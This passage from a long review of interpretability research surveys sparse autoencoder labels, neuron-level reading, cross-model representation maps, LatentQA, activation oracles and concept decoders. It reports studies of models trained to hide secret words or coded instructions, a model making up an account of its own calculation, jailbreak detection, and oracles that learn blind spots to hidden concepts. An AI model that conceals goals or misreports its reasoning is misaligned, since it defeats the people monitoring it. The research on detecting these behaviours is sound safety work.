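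Labels also introduce errors. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so nobody searching the labels for Italy would have found it. In AxBench, using 144 labelled examples per concept to choose the feature, rather than choosing it by its label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. This suggests that the dictionary held a usable feature for most concepts, but choosing by label picked the wrong one. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

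Better labels also help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On AxBench, the selected features steered a model nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of further training, but less well than prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches at a time, so the result doesn't show that a feature exists for every concept someone might look for. Labelling features from tagged examples also removes much of the original appeal, since anyone who has such examples could fit a probe to them instead.

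### Concepts nobody thought to ask about

The main defence of SAEs is that a probe can only test for a concept that someone has already thought of. Wu and colleagues, whose results were very unfavourable to SAEs, accept that the supervised methods in their comparison require the concepts to be specified in advance and that SAEs don't.

There is some evidence for this defence. One of the 113 tasks was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. A single SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to discover that the ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found the same flaw in the data without an SAE, though this took the extra step of running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it responded most.

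A feature that responded to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels in a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote went against the original label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the single feature, which had been learned without labels, was clearly more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels. That advantage would be useful in the vault, where some labels would be wrong. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have been worse where the labels were right, and choosing between them would require knowing which labels to distrust.

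SAEs seem more useful for finding questions to ask than for answering them. Once someone notices a concept through a feature, they can collect examples of it and fit a probe, which will usually detect the concept more accurately than the feature does.

### Reading the neurons directly

Several pieces of work in 2026 dispute the assumption behind all of this, that the network's own units are unreadable. These units are the neurons inside each layer, not the numbers in the activation. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the running total. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar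 task.

In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of that evidence in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with a famous neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, but they did not mix unrelated concepts. This is a problem for the superposition hypothesis, which predicts more mixing in smaller networks.

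For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Roughly 90% of these halves, or "poles", had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The change is due partly to better tools and newer models, and partly to a broader idea of what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as natural growth from a single root, though a stricter judge might count two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and on how many weak responses one includes.

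A better test is whether a description predicts what a neuron will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, tests this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote descriptions of the model's neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong values with ones guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

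In November, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The link is that it adds the token "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. The neuron's automatic description, based on when it responds, doesn't mention John. The paper found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron that did one job in one text and an unrelated job in another would still pass the test. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning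 across most of the network.

If these results hold up, people can study this part of the network without training a dictionary or accepting its reconstruction errors. They would still need to label the neurons and find the right ones among a great many. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examined the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they studied for each token, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the error within the same rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A full account of what a large model does with one token would therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even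 if each one were perfectly clear. The choice of test texts also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people want interpretability largely for behaviour nobody anticipated, which ordinary text may not bring out.

Neurons have much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAE features when used to read activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without any training, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword or similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had given a model, a task that again involves discovering what to ask.

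Neurons are only part of the network. Most probes read from the running total, which also contains the outputs of the attention steps that move information between tokens. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview from The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam describes the neurons as already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects the running total and the attention steps each to need a different tool.

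## Mapping one model's representation into another's

Labelling features or neurons takes a lot of work, and people have to repeat it for every new model and layer they study. A possible shortcut is to label one model's representation carefully and translate other models' activations into it. The conversion t is then a map between two networks. Fitting it requires no labels, only inputs that both networks can process.

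### Fitting the map

Let h(x) be the new model's activation for an input x, and g(x) the activation of a second model whose space people can already query. Run both models on the same inputs and choose a matrix W and an offset b that minimise

average over inputs of ‖W h(x) + b − g(x)‖²

This is ordinary linear regression, repeated for each number in g. To ask about a concept, take its direction w in the second space and compute

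w·(W h + b) = (Wᵀw)·h + w·b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the original activation h, with weights Wᵀw. A linear map therefore can't reveal anything that a linear probe on h couldn't. But it supplies the probe's weights, without labelled examples, for every concept that has a direction in the second space.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, took image networks trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fitted a linear map from each network's representation to CLIP's. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network trained together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so any phrase has a direction in its space. To look for "red food", they put the phrase into sentences such as "a photo of red food", averaged the vectors from CLIP's text network, and found the mapped images closest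 to the average.

Some networks trained without class labels sorted images into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. On another dataset, the mapped activations detected 28 attributes with an average AUROC of 0.8. A linear classifier using only those 28 scores identified the object's class 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for one using the true attributes. The method also worked in reverse. It mapped the vectors that a classifier uses for its classes into CLIP's space, and a language model turned each vector into one word. Human judges found the word relevant for 92–95% of classes.

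Most of the networks did barely better than chance at recognising digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the networks had never learned what distinguishes one digit from another, because that is of little use for ImageNet photographs. But CLIP also struggled with digits, and the map was fitted to photographs, so the problem could be in the networks, CLIP or the map. A probe trained on labelled digits would show whether the original activations had the information, but it would need the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

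### A labelled atlas for language models

Language models have no equivalent of CLIP's text network, so in *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder as the labelled space. Their "atlas" was a dictionary of about 16,000 automatically labelled features for Gemma 2 2B. They ran 500,000 short texts through Gemma and each new model, including GPT-2 and versions of Qwen, Ministral and Llama. Models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers kept only each unit's highest value over each text. To query a concept such as chess, they selected the relevant atlas features and used the map to find the matching direction in the new model.

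Orthogonal Procrustes worked best of the several methods compared for fitting the map. It allows only rotations and reflections, so it preserves lengths and angles.

| Test | Chance or random direction | Linear regression | Rotation or reflection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding texts that activate an atlas feature (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.81–0.86 |
| The same, average precision | 0.046 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.36–0.49 |
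| Finding the neuron for a concept (1 = always ranked first) | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Steering Llama at several layers (0–100) | 1.6 | 7.2 | 85.1 |

The first two rows cover ten layers in six models, and the third covers 454 neurons in one layer of Llama. The restricted map reached most of its performance with 50,000 texts. Regression found the right neurons fairly well with 10,000 texts but got much worse with more. The steering score measures only whether the output expresses the concept, not whether it is still fluent, so it can't be compared with AxBench's.

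The first two rows measure agreement with the atlas, so they can't reveal mistakes in it. If a feature in the atlas has the wrong label, an accurate map transfers that label to every new model.

Other researchers have moved steering vectors between models of different sizes. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used a least-squares map between the vectors the models use for their output tokens. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used maps between activations to steer large models with vectors from small ones, but noted that another study had mixed or negative results with linear maps.

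### Sharing a decoder

The second model can provide a decoder that answers in words instead of a list of labels. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), one language model answers questions about the activations of several others. An adapter, trained separately for each model and layer, turns an activation into a series of vectors that take the place of words in the decoder's input. The adapter first learns to make the decoder reproduce the text that led to the activation. Then the adapter and a small set of extra weights in the decoder learn to answer questions such as "What was this person's profession?"

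When Qwen3-4B decoded Llama-3.1-8B's activations, its answers scored 0.274 for overlap with the reference answers. Llama scored 0.286 when decoding its own activations, and two earlier methods that also used Llama to decode its own activations scored 0.273 and 0.285. Reusing decoder weights trained to decode Qwen's activations, and training only a new adapter for Llama, gave 0.257. Without the adapter's output, the trained decoder still did fairly well on classification questions, which it could partly answer from the form of the question. It did much worse at recalling facts and summarising, so those answers depended on the activations.

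This is weaker evidence than a linear map would be that the two models organise information alike, because the adapter has about 241 million weights and can do much of the computation itself. Every question was also about the input text, which was at most 64 tokens long. The first stage trains the adapter to recover that text, so the system may be answering by text inversion, which means reconstructing the text and reading the answer from it.

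A small experiment in 2026 used a linear map instead. Anthropic had released verbalizers, models that describe activations in words, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. The experimenter fitted a map from Qwen to Gemma on Wikipedia sentences, sent 45 of Qwen's SAE features through it, and had Gemma's verbalizer describe the results. Each description was closer in meaning to the Qwen verbalizer's description of the same feature than to descriptions of the other features, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where identical meanings score 1. Blending each direction with an average Gemma activation raised this margin to 0.21. Gemma's verbalizer described one feature labeled "food and recipes" as the preparation of mushrooms, and a reader with only that description couldn't have known it was too narrow. Regression did better than a rotation here, the reverse of the atlas result, so it isn't clear which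 kind of map is better in general.

### Why the maps might exist

There is no obvious reason why the representations of two separately trained networks should be rotations of each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data and training tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three causes: fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

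They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world of separate events, in which every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, identifies its event exactly. Take a network f that learns to tell which observations occur close together. Under mild conditions, the best such network satisfies

f(x)·f(y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ] + constant

where P(x, y) is the probability of observing x and y close together. The right-hand side depends only on the events, so it is the same for a network that sees pictures and one that reads text. When two sets of vectors have the same products for every pair, up to a constant, one set is a rotation or reflection of the other once their averages have been subtracted. In that world, the map that worked best for the atlas would be exact.

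Huh and colleagues expect the information that two models share to limit how closely they can align, and real observations leave some information out. To measure alignment, they took pictures and their captions from Wikipedia, found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, which is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, but far from complete agreement.

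Other measures of similarity are less reliable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some scores rise with a network's width even when two representations are unrelated, and that taking the best match over all pairs of layers favours deeper networks. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and measuring how far the score for the true pairing exceeded the scores for the shuffled ones. The correlation with language-model ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, which compares similarities across all inputs, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between them. This doesn't guarantee that a linear map will fit well.

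Part of this is still disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction can remove the trend in CKA because it applies to the best match over layers. When they compared fixed layers, at the middle or end of the network, the trend kept its direction, so they consider convergence in overall geometry an open question. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, which suggests that much of the resemblance comes from their shared design. The models converged mainly in how they process input, and most strongly on hard problems where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a more modest claim, that models with large training sets develop similar useful structures.

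People can test directly whether a particular map works without resolving this dispute. The dispute matters for predicting whether maps will keep working as models improve, and whether they will work for concepts that nobody has tested.

### Concepts that any learner would need

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner's concept is guaranteed to be translatable into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, A and B. Both variables satisfy mediation, which means that once you know the variable's value, also knowing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂. Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy if you can work out its value from either set alone.

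They prove that if A satisfies both conditions, then B determines A, whatever B is. A can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it is something the two sets share, and B accounts for everything they share. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and Alice's concept can be a function of each only if each set determines it. If the conditions hold approximately, the translation is approximate too.

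The temperature of a gas is an example. Two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature but their molecules are otherwise unrelated, and you can find the temperature from either portion. The exact bias of a coin meets only the first condition. Once you know it, one batch of 1,000 tosses doesn't help you predict another, but you can only estimate it from either batch. Whether the coin favours heads fails the first condition but nearly meets the second. You can usually tell from either batch, but even when you know, the share of heads in one batch still helps to predict the share in the other.

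The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The function may not be linear or easy to find, and many sets of observations have no natural latent. A hidden theft also fits the theorem's conditions badly, because a thief who fakes the footage ensures that most of the observations, taken alone, don't reveal whether the diamond is there. And a new model that predicts better than the old one makes some different predictions, so the guarantee covers only the observations on which their predictions still match.

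### What a good fit can hide

The regression's target is g(x), the labelled model's representation of each input x. If that representation leaves out something about the input, a map that fits perfectly will leave it out too.

In the vault example, let v be 1 if the footage shows the diamond and 0 if not, and let s be 1 if the diamond is really there and 0 if not. Suppose the new model's activation contains both, h = (v, s), while an older model's contains only v, so g = v. People have labelled g "diamond in the vault" because it was right in every case they could check. If the shared inputs include hidden thefts, the best map from h to g gives v a weight of 1 and s a weight of 0. This map has zero error, but it discards s, the only number that reveals the theft. If the shared inputs include no hidden thefts, v and s are always equal, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The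 smallest such weights are ½ and ½, and with them the map outputs ½ for a hidden theft.

The first map is a close relative of the human simulator, with an older model in place of the person.

Regression can drop a concept that the labelled space lacks, but a rotation between spaces of equal size can't, because it preserves lengths. It maps the concept to some direction in the labelled space, and people will interpret that direction using whichever labels are nearby, with no sign that those labels don't fit.

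Either problem is hard to detect from average error. Squared error weights each direction by how much it varies, so a map could explain 99.9% of the variance and still lose a direction that accounts for the other 0.1%. A concept that is rare in the shared inputs, as tampering would be, contributes very little variance.

A mapping also tends to fit better from a richer representation to a simpler one, even though that direction loses more information. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran one model up to a middle or later layer, mapped the activation into a second model, and let the second model finish the prediction. Mapping from Gemma 2 9B to the 2B model gave a prediction loss 8.3% higher than the 2B model's own, while mapping from 2B to 9B gave a loss 39% higher than the 9B model's own. Antonello, Vo and colleagues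 (2021), in *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations is Reflected in Brain Responses*, found a similar asymmetry among 100 representations of language. For instance, a representation of parts of speech may be easy to predict from others but poor at predicting them. So when someone maps a large new model into a small, well-labelled one, the error is low partly because the small model's representation contains less to predict.

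Mapping an activation into the labelled space and back gives some idea of what the mapping loses. Chen and colleagues found that mapping from the 2B model to the 9B model and back raised the loss by less than 1%, while mapping from 9B to 2B and back raised it by 13%. When they moved the smaller model's sparse autoencoder to the larger model, it left 21–42% of the variance in the activations unexplained, partly because it could use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. A round trip that loses nothing would show that the information reached the labelled space, but the information may still lie along directions that no label describes.

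## Training language models to answer questions about activations

People can use a labelled direction to answer only one question, such as whether a text is about chess. A language model can instead serve as a single reader r(h, q) that takes an activation h and a query q written in words, whereas the earlier statement of the problem allowed a different reader for each query. People train this reader once and can then ask it any question, including ones that nobody anticipated during training. Whether those answers are correct depends on how well the reader generalises. Each answer also requires running a language model, which takes far more compute than a probe's weighted sum.

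### LatentQA

Earlier methods such as SelfIE and Patchscopes took an activation from a model, put it into a copy of the model in place of a word, and let the copy continue writing. They were brittle because the copy's early layers normally receive word vectors, which look quite different from activations in the middle of the network. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) therefore trained the copy, called a decoder, to answer questions about the activations it received.

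Training requires questions with known answers, but nobody can look at an activation and write down what it means. Pan and colleagues dealt with this by choosing in advance what the activation should contain. They gave a model an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, followed by an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, wrote questions and answers about the behaviour the instruction should cause. For example, the right answer to "How will the assistant speak?" was "Like a pirate". The full set had 16,732 items, covering 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 pieces of information supplied in a prompt.

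A decoder that received the activations for the instruction could learn only to recover the word "pirate" from them. So for part of the training, the decoder received only the activations for the question about the sky. These still contained some information about the instruction, which the model's attention had carried over from the earlier tokens.

In one test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a hidden instruction to play one of 25 scientists, none of whom appeared in the decoder's training. The decoder received activations from the user's message alone and had to name the scientist's most famous discovery. GPT-4 then matched that answer to a scientist. This method identified the right scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the whole written conversation. In one conversation, the model's reply mentioned a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, but the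 decoder's answer was about information theory, which pointed to Shannon.

In a second test, which is harder to interpret, the decoder received the activation for a subject, such as Italy, and answered a question about it, such as what its currency is. Over six kinds of question, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 38% for linear probes. But the decoder is itself a language model, so it could identify Italy from the activation and supply the euro from its own training. A probe had to find the currency in the activation or learn the link between country and currency from its labelled examples. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the target model had worked out the currency.

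### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained the same kind of reader on much broader data, with the aim of making it useful for any question. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model and works as follows:

1. Run the target model on a text and save its activations v₁, …, v_K at one layer, one for each of K tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, K placeholder tokens (question marks, in practice) and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
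3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the later layers process the result and write an answer.

The third step first rescales the saved activation. If hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder i, the new value is

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ × vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If hᵢ has length 5 and vᵢ has length 20, the oracle adds a quarter of vᵢ. This lets it accept activations from any layer without further adjustment, but it receives only their direction and loses their original length. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing hᵢ instead of adding to it. During training, the activations at the placeholders then grew up to 100,000 times longer.

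Training repeats these steps with questions whose answers people already know, and minimises

loss = −Σ log p(next answer token | earlier answer tokens, q, v₁, …, v_K)

by adjusting a small set of extra weights in the oracle. The target model stays fixed. About a million examples went into the training, of three kinds.

| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
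| Hidden instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction the model received |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before or after? | The text itself |

The nearby-text task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like from web pages and chat logs. Training on it also improved the oracle's answers to other questions. When Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples, an oracle trained on a mixture with 60% nearby-text examples did better on most tests than one trained only on the other two kinds. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on a single graphics processor.

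### Tests on models with hidden facts

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on information that appeared nowhere in the text. They used models fine-tuned to hide something, but they had trained each oracle only on activations from the original model.

Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B were trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. When researchers demanded the word, the models gave harmless replies. The researchers then passed the activations to the oracle and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. In another test, versions of Llama-3.3-70B followed a coded instruction that they had been trained not to reveal. The oracle scored 59% on this test, and the best earlier method scored 52%. The oracle also did better than the earlier methods at recovering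 what a model had learned about its user's gender. But on one of the three tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that uses no activations, which starts a sentence such as "The secret is" as if the user were writing it and lets the model finish.

The oracles could also interpret the difference between two activations, although they had not been trained on such differences. The researchers trained a model to imitate bad advice, for instance about money, then gave the original and altered models the same harmless request for a joke. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and asked the oracle to describe the result. An AI agent used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the altered model had been trained on. The guesses averaged about 2 out of 5, similar to the score of a specialised method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 meant identifying the topic, such as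 finance, without noticing that the advice was bad.

The oracles did worst on models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to supply a fact such as their favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Asking the altered models directly worked better because they weren't hiding anything, and they answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the facts were not firmly encoded in the activations, since the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

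These scores matter more for an oracle than for a probe, because an oracle writes a fluent sentence whether it is right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the sentence doesn't show how certain the oracle is. An auditor who got a secret word from the Gemma oracle would need another way to tell whether it was one of the 21%.

### A list of concepts between activation and answer

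One way to make answers easier to check is to limit what the answering model receives. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, split the reader into two parts. An encoder turns each activation a into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers the question from that list alone. The encoder computes

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

W_enc holds 32,768 directions, one for each concept. TopK keeps the 16 largest values and sets the others to zero, and W_emb turns the result into a vector that the decoder can take as input. The encoder doesn't receive the question as input, so the concepts it selects have to be useful for many questions.

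Huang and colleagues trained a system that resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns concepts by predicting the text that comes next instead of rebuilding the activation. They cut web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens each. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processed the first two pieces, and an encoder turned its activations for the second into concepts. A decoder then had to predict the third piece from those concepts. Afterwards the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about user attributes the model had inferred, such as marital status. Another program wrote a description of every concept, so people could inspect the concepts the decoder was given for any answer.

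With enough training text, the decoder answered questions about users' age and gender, which it had not been trained on, about as accurately as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. Limiting the decoder to a short list of concepts hurt its performance more in some other tests. In one, the researchers asked Llama for a prime number such as the 9,973rd and included the answer in the request as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked Llama how it had found the number, it tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder often revealed the hint, but it did best when the researchers removed the limit on concepts. Text inversion would also have exposed the hint, because it was in the user's message. Removing the limit also more than tripled the decoder's score on one of three types of jailbreak. On another, which disguised a dangerous request as a dream, the decoder with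 16 concepts identified what the model was about to do in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%.

Llama refused 50 harmful requests, typically citing the user's safety. The researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts in the concept list had a description that included legal contexts. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept's presence only weakly supports the decoder's answers about liability.

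In the second example, Llama compares numbers such as 9.11 and 9.9 and often picks the wrong one as the larger. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Other researchers had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected these errors. In both examples, the list of active concepts made the decoder's claim more plausible, but only the earlier experiment on neurons showed that the model was using the information.

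### Whether scale will help

Steinhardt, who worked on both LatentQA and predictive concept decoders, makes a general case for such readers in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). He proposes choosing a task that a system can do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure, such as predicting the network's behaviour from its activations. Researchers would then train an AI assistant on that task with a lot of data, and build in a way for people to extract what it has learned. Because the network's behaviour provides the correct answers, the assistant should keep improving with more data and computing power. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they correctly undo superposition.

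Some of the evidence supports this. In the conference version of *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) report that accuracy at identifying the hidden scientist rose from 12% with a model of 1 billion weights to 88% with 3 billion and 92% with 8 billion. But the target model and the decoder grew together, so part of the gain could come from larger target models having activations that are easier to read. Huang and colleagues also found that concept decoders improved at most tasks with more training text.

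But their concepts stopped becoming much easier to interpret somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens of training. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same text, with 50 active features per token, overtook them. Huang and colleagues suspect that predicting text may be too easy for the encoder to keep learning from it. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about oracles in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. An oracle's loss on nearby text falls steadily with more training, but the oracle may be learning surface statistics that don't help it answer questions. Steinhardt's argument depends on a training task that requires understanding the network, and it isn't clear that anyone has found one that can also grow without limit.

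### Better training questions

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the first oracles on a range of safety tasks. Bauer and colleagues took two problems from that work, false details and answers too vague to be wrong. They traced part of the trouble to the LatentQA questions. These often ask about a detail of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain, so an oracle that has to answer anyway learns to guess or to stay vague.

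Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new questions from the target model's written reasoning. It split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that part. For instance, the activations might show that the model is about to abandon an approach before it has written anything to that effect.

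Bauer and colleagues then changed one part of the original recipe at a time and scored each resulting oracle on AObench, a set of tests they built. A score of 0 is chance level.

| Change to the original recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Nearby-text task uses the model's own writing instead of web pages | 0.274 |
| New questions replace those from LatentQA | 0.310 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

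The full recipe also used activations from five adjacent layers, a little past the middle of the network, and doubled the strength at which the oracle adds them to its own activations. Reading five layers raised the score by about 0.05 when tested separately. The stronger injection hardly changed the overall score but reduced false details. With the full recipe, the score for avoiding false details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. It had dropped at first because the new questions made the oracle more specific, which made its errors easier to detect. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial, and they report that the oracles still make things up frequently.

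The number of tokens also matters. An oracle asked to explain why a model was about to change its line of reasoning averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The same underlying model scored below 2.10 when it read the full text. Much of the relevant information is evidently spread over many tokens, though giving the oracle more activations also makes the text easier to reconstruct.

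Bauer and colleagues trained oracles to answer narrow questions for which labels existed. The oracles usually matched a linear probe, which is simpler, but never clearly beat one. Oracles are more useful for open questions, such as why a model changed its answer, although in many settings reading the model's written reasoning gives the same insight.

They also tried rewarding the oracle for specific, informative answers, which helped on some tests and hurt on others. The main obstacle was that the language model giving the rewards couldn't reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones. Rewards worked better in *PRISM* (2026), which trains a reader for the narrower job of recovering the instructions a model is following. Reinforcement learning raised the reader's judge score on hidden objectives from 0.436 to 0.686, compared with 0.365 for activation oracles and 0.194 for LatentQA. Oracles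 may not be the best way to get answers in words. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an oracle averaged an AUROC of 0.796 on five tests for misbehaviour, compared with 0.907 for a model trained to report on itself.

### Oracles that learn to overlook a concept

Companies keep training their models further, and an oracle made for the original may work less well on a later version. Bauer and colleagues list training a new oracle on the later model's activations among the directions they find exciting. However, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make an oracle worse at reporting what the further training added.

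They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some versions gave clues without saying the word, and others refused to discuss it. For half of the models of each kind, ordinary conversations made up half of the training data. They then used Karvonen and colleagues' recipe to train an oracle for each of the 20 models. Every oracle was trained on the same questions and answers, so the oracles differed only in which model's activations they learned from. They also trained one oracle on the original model. The figures below are for models that gave clues and had no ordinary conversations in their training data.

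| Oracle trained on activations from | Names the hidden word | Names it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Oracles trained on any altered model lost some accuracy, and they lost the most when that model had the same hidden word as the model being tested. All the oracles did worse on models that refused to discuss their word, and the differences between oracles were smaller. Even on those models, training on the same word gave no reliable advantage over training on a different one.

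The blind spot is in the oracle rather than in the model it examines. Bersia and Gaintseva trained further models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On these models, an oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse.

They then looked for where the oracle loses the word. A linear probe on a late layer could still identify the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, so the information had reached that layer. But when they converted the same activations directly into predictions of the next word, the hidden word often ranked far down the list. Its rank was only slightly worse than in the original oracle in the early layers, but much worse in the later ones. Finally, they removed the oracle's extra weights from a few layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 restored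 the hidden word's probability the most, while removing them from the early layers didn't help. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that training leaves the concept in the oracle's activations but changes how the middle and later layers turn it into an answer.

The training loss may explain this effect, though their experiments don't establish the cause. If a model's activations carry a trace of "moon" whatever the text is about, the trace appears in every training example and doesn't help the oracle find the correct answer. None of the training questions ask about the trace, either. An oracle that mentioned the moon would nearly always be wrong, so training rewards ignoring the trace.

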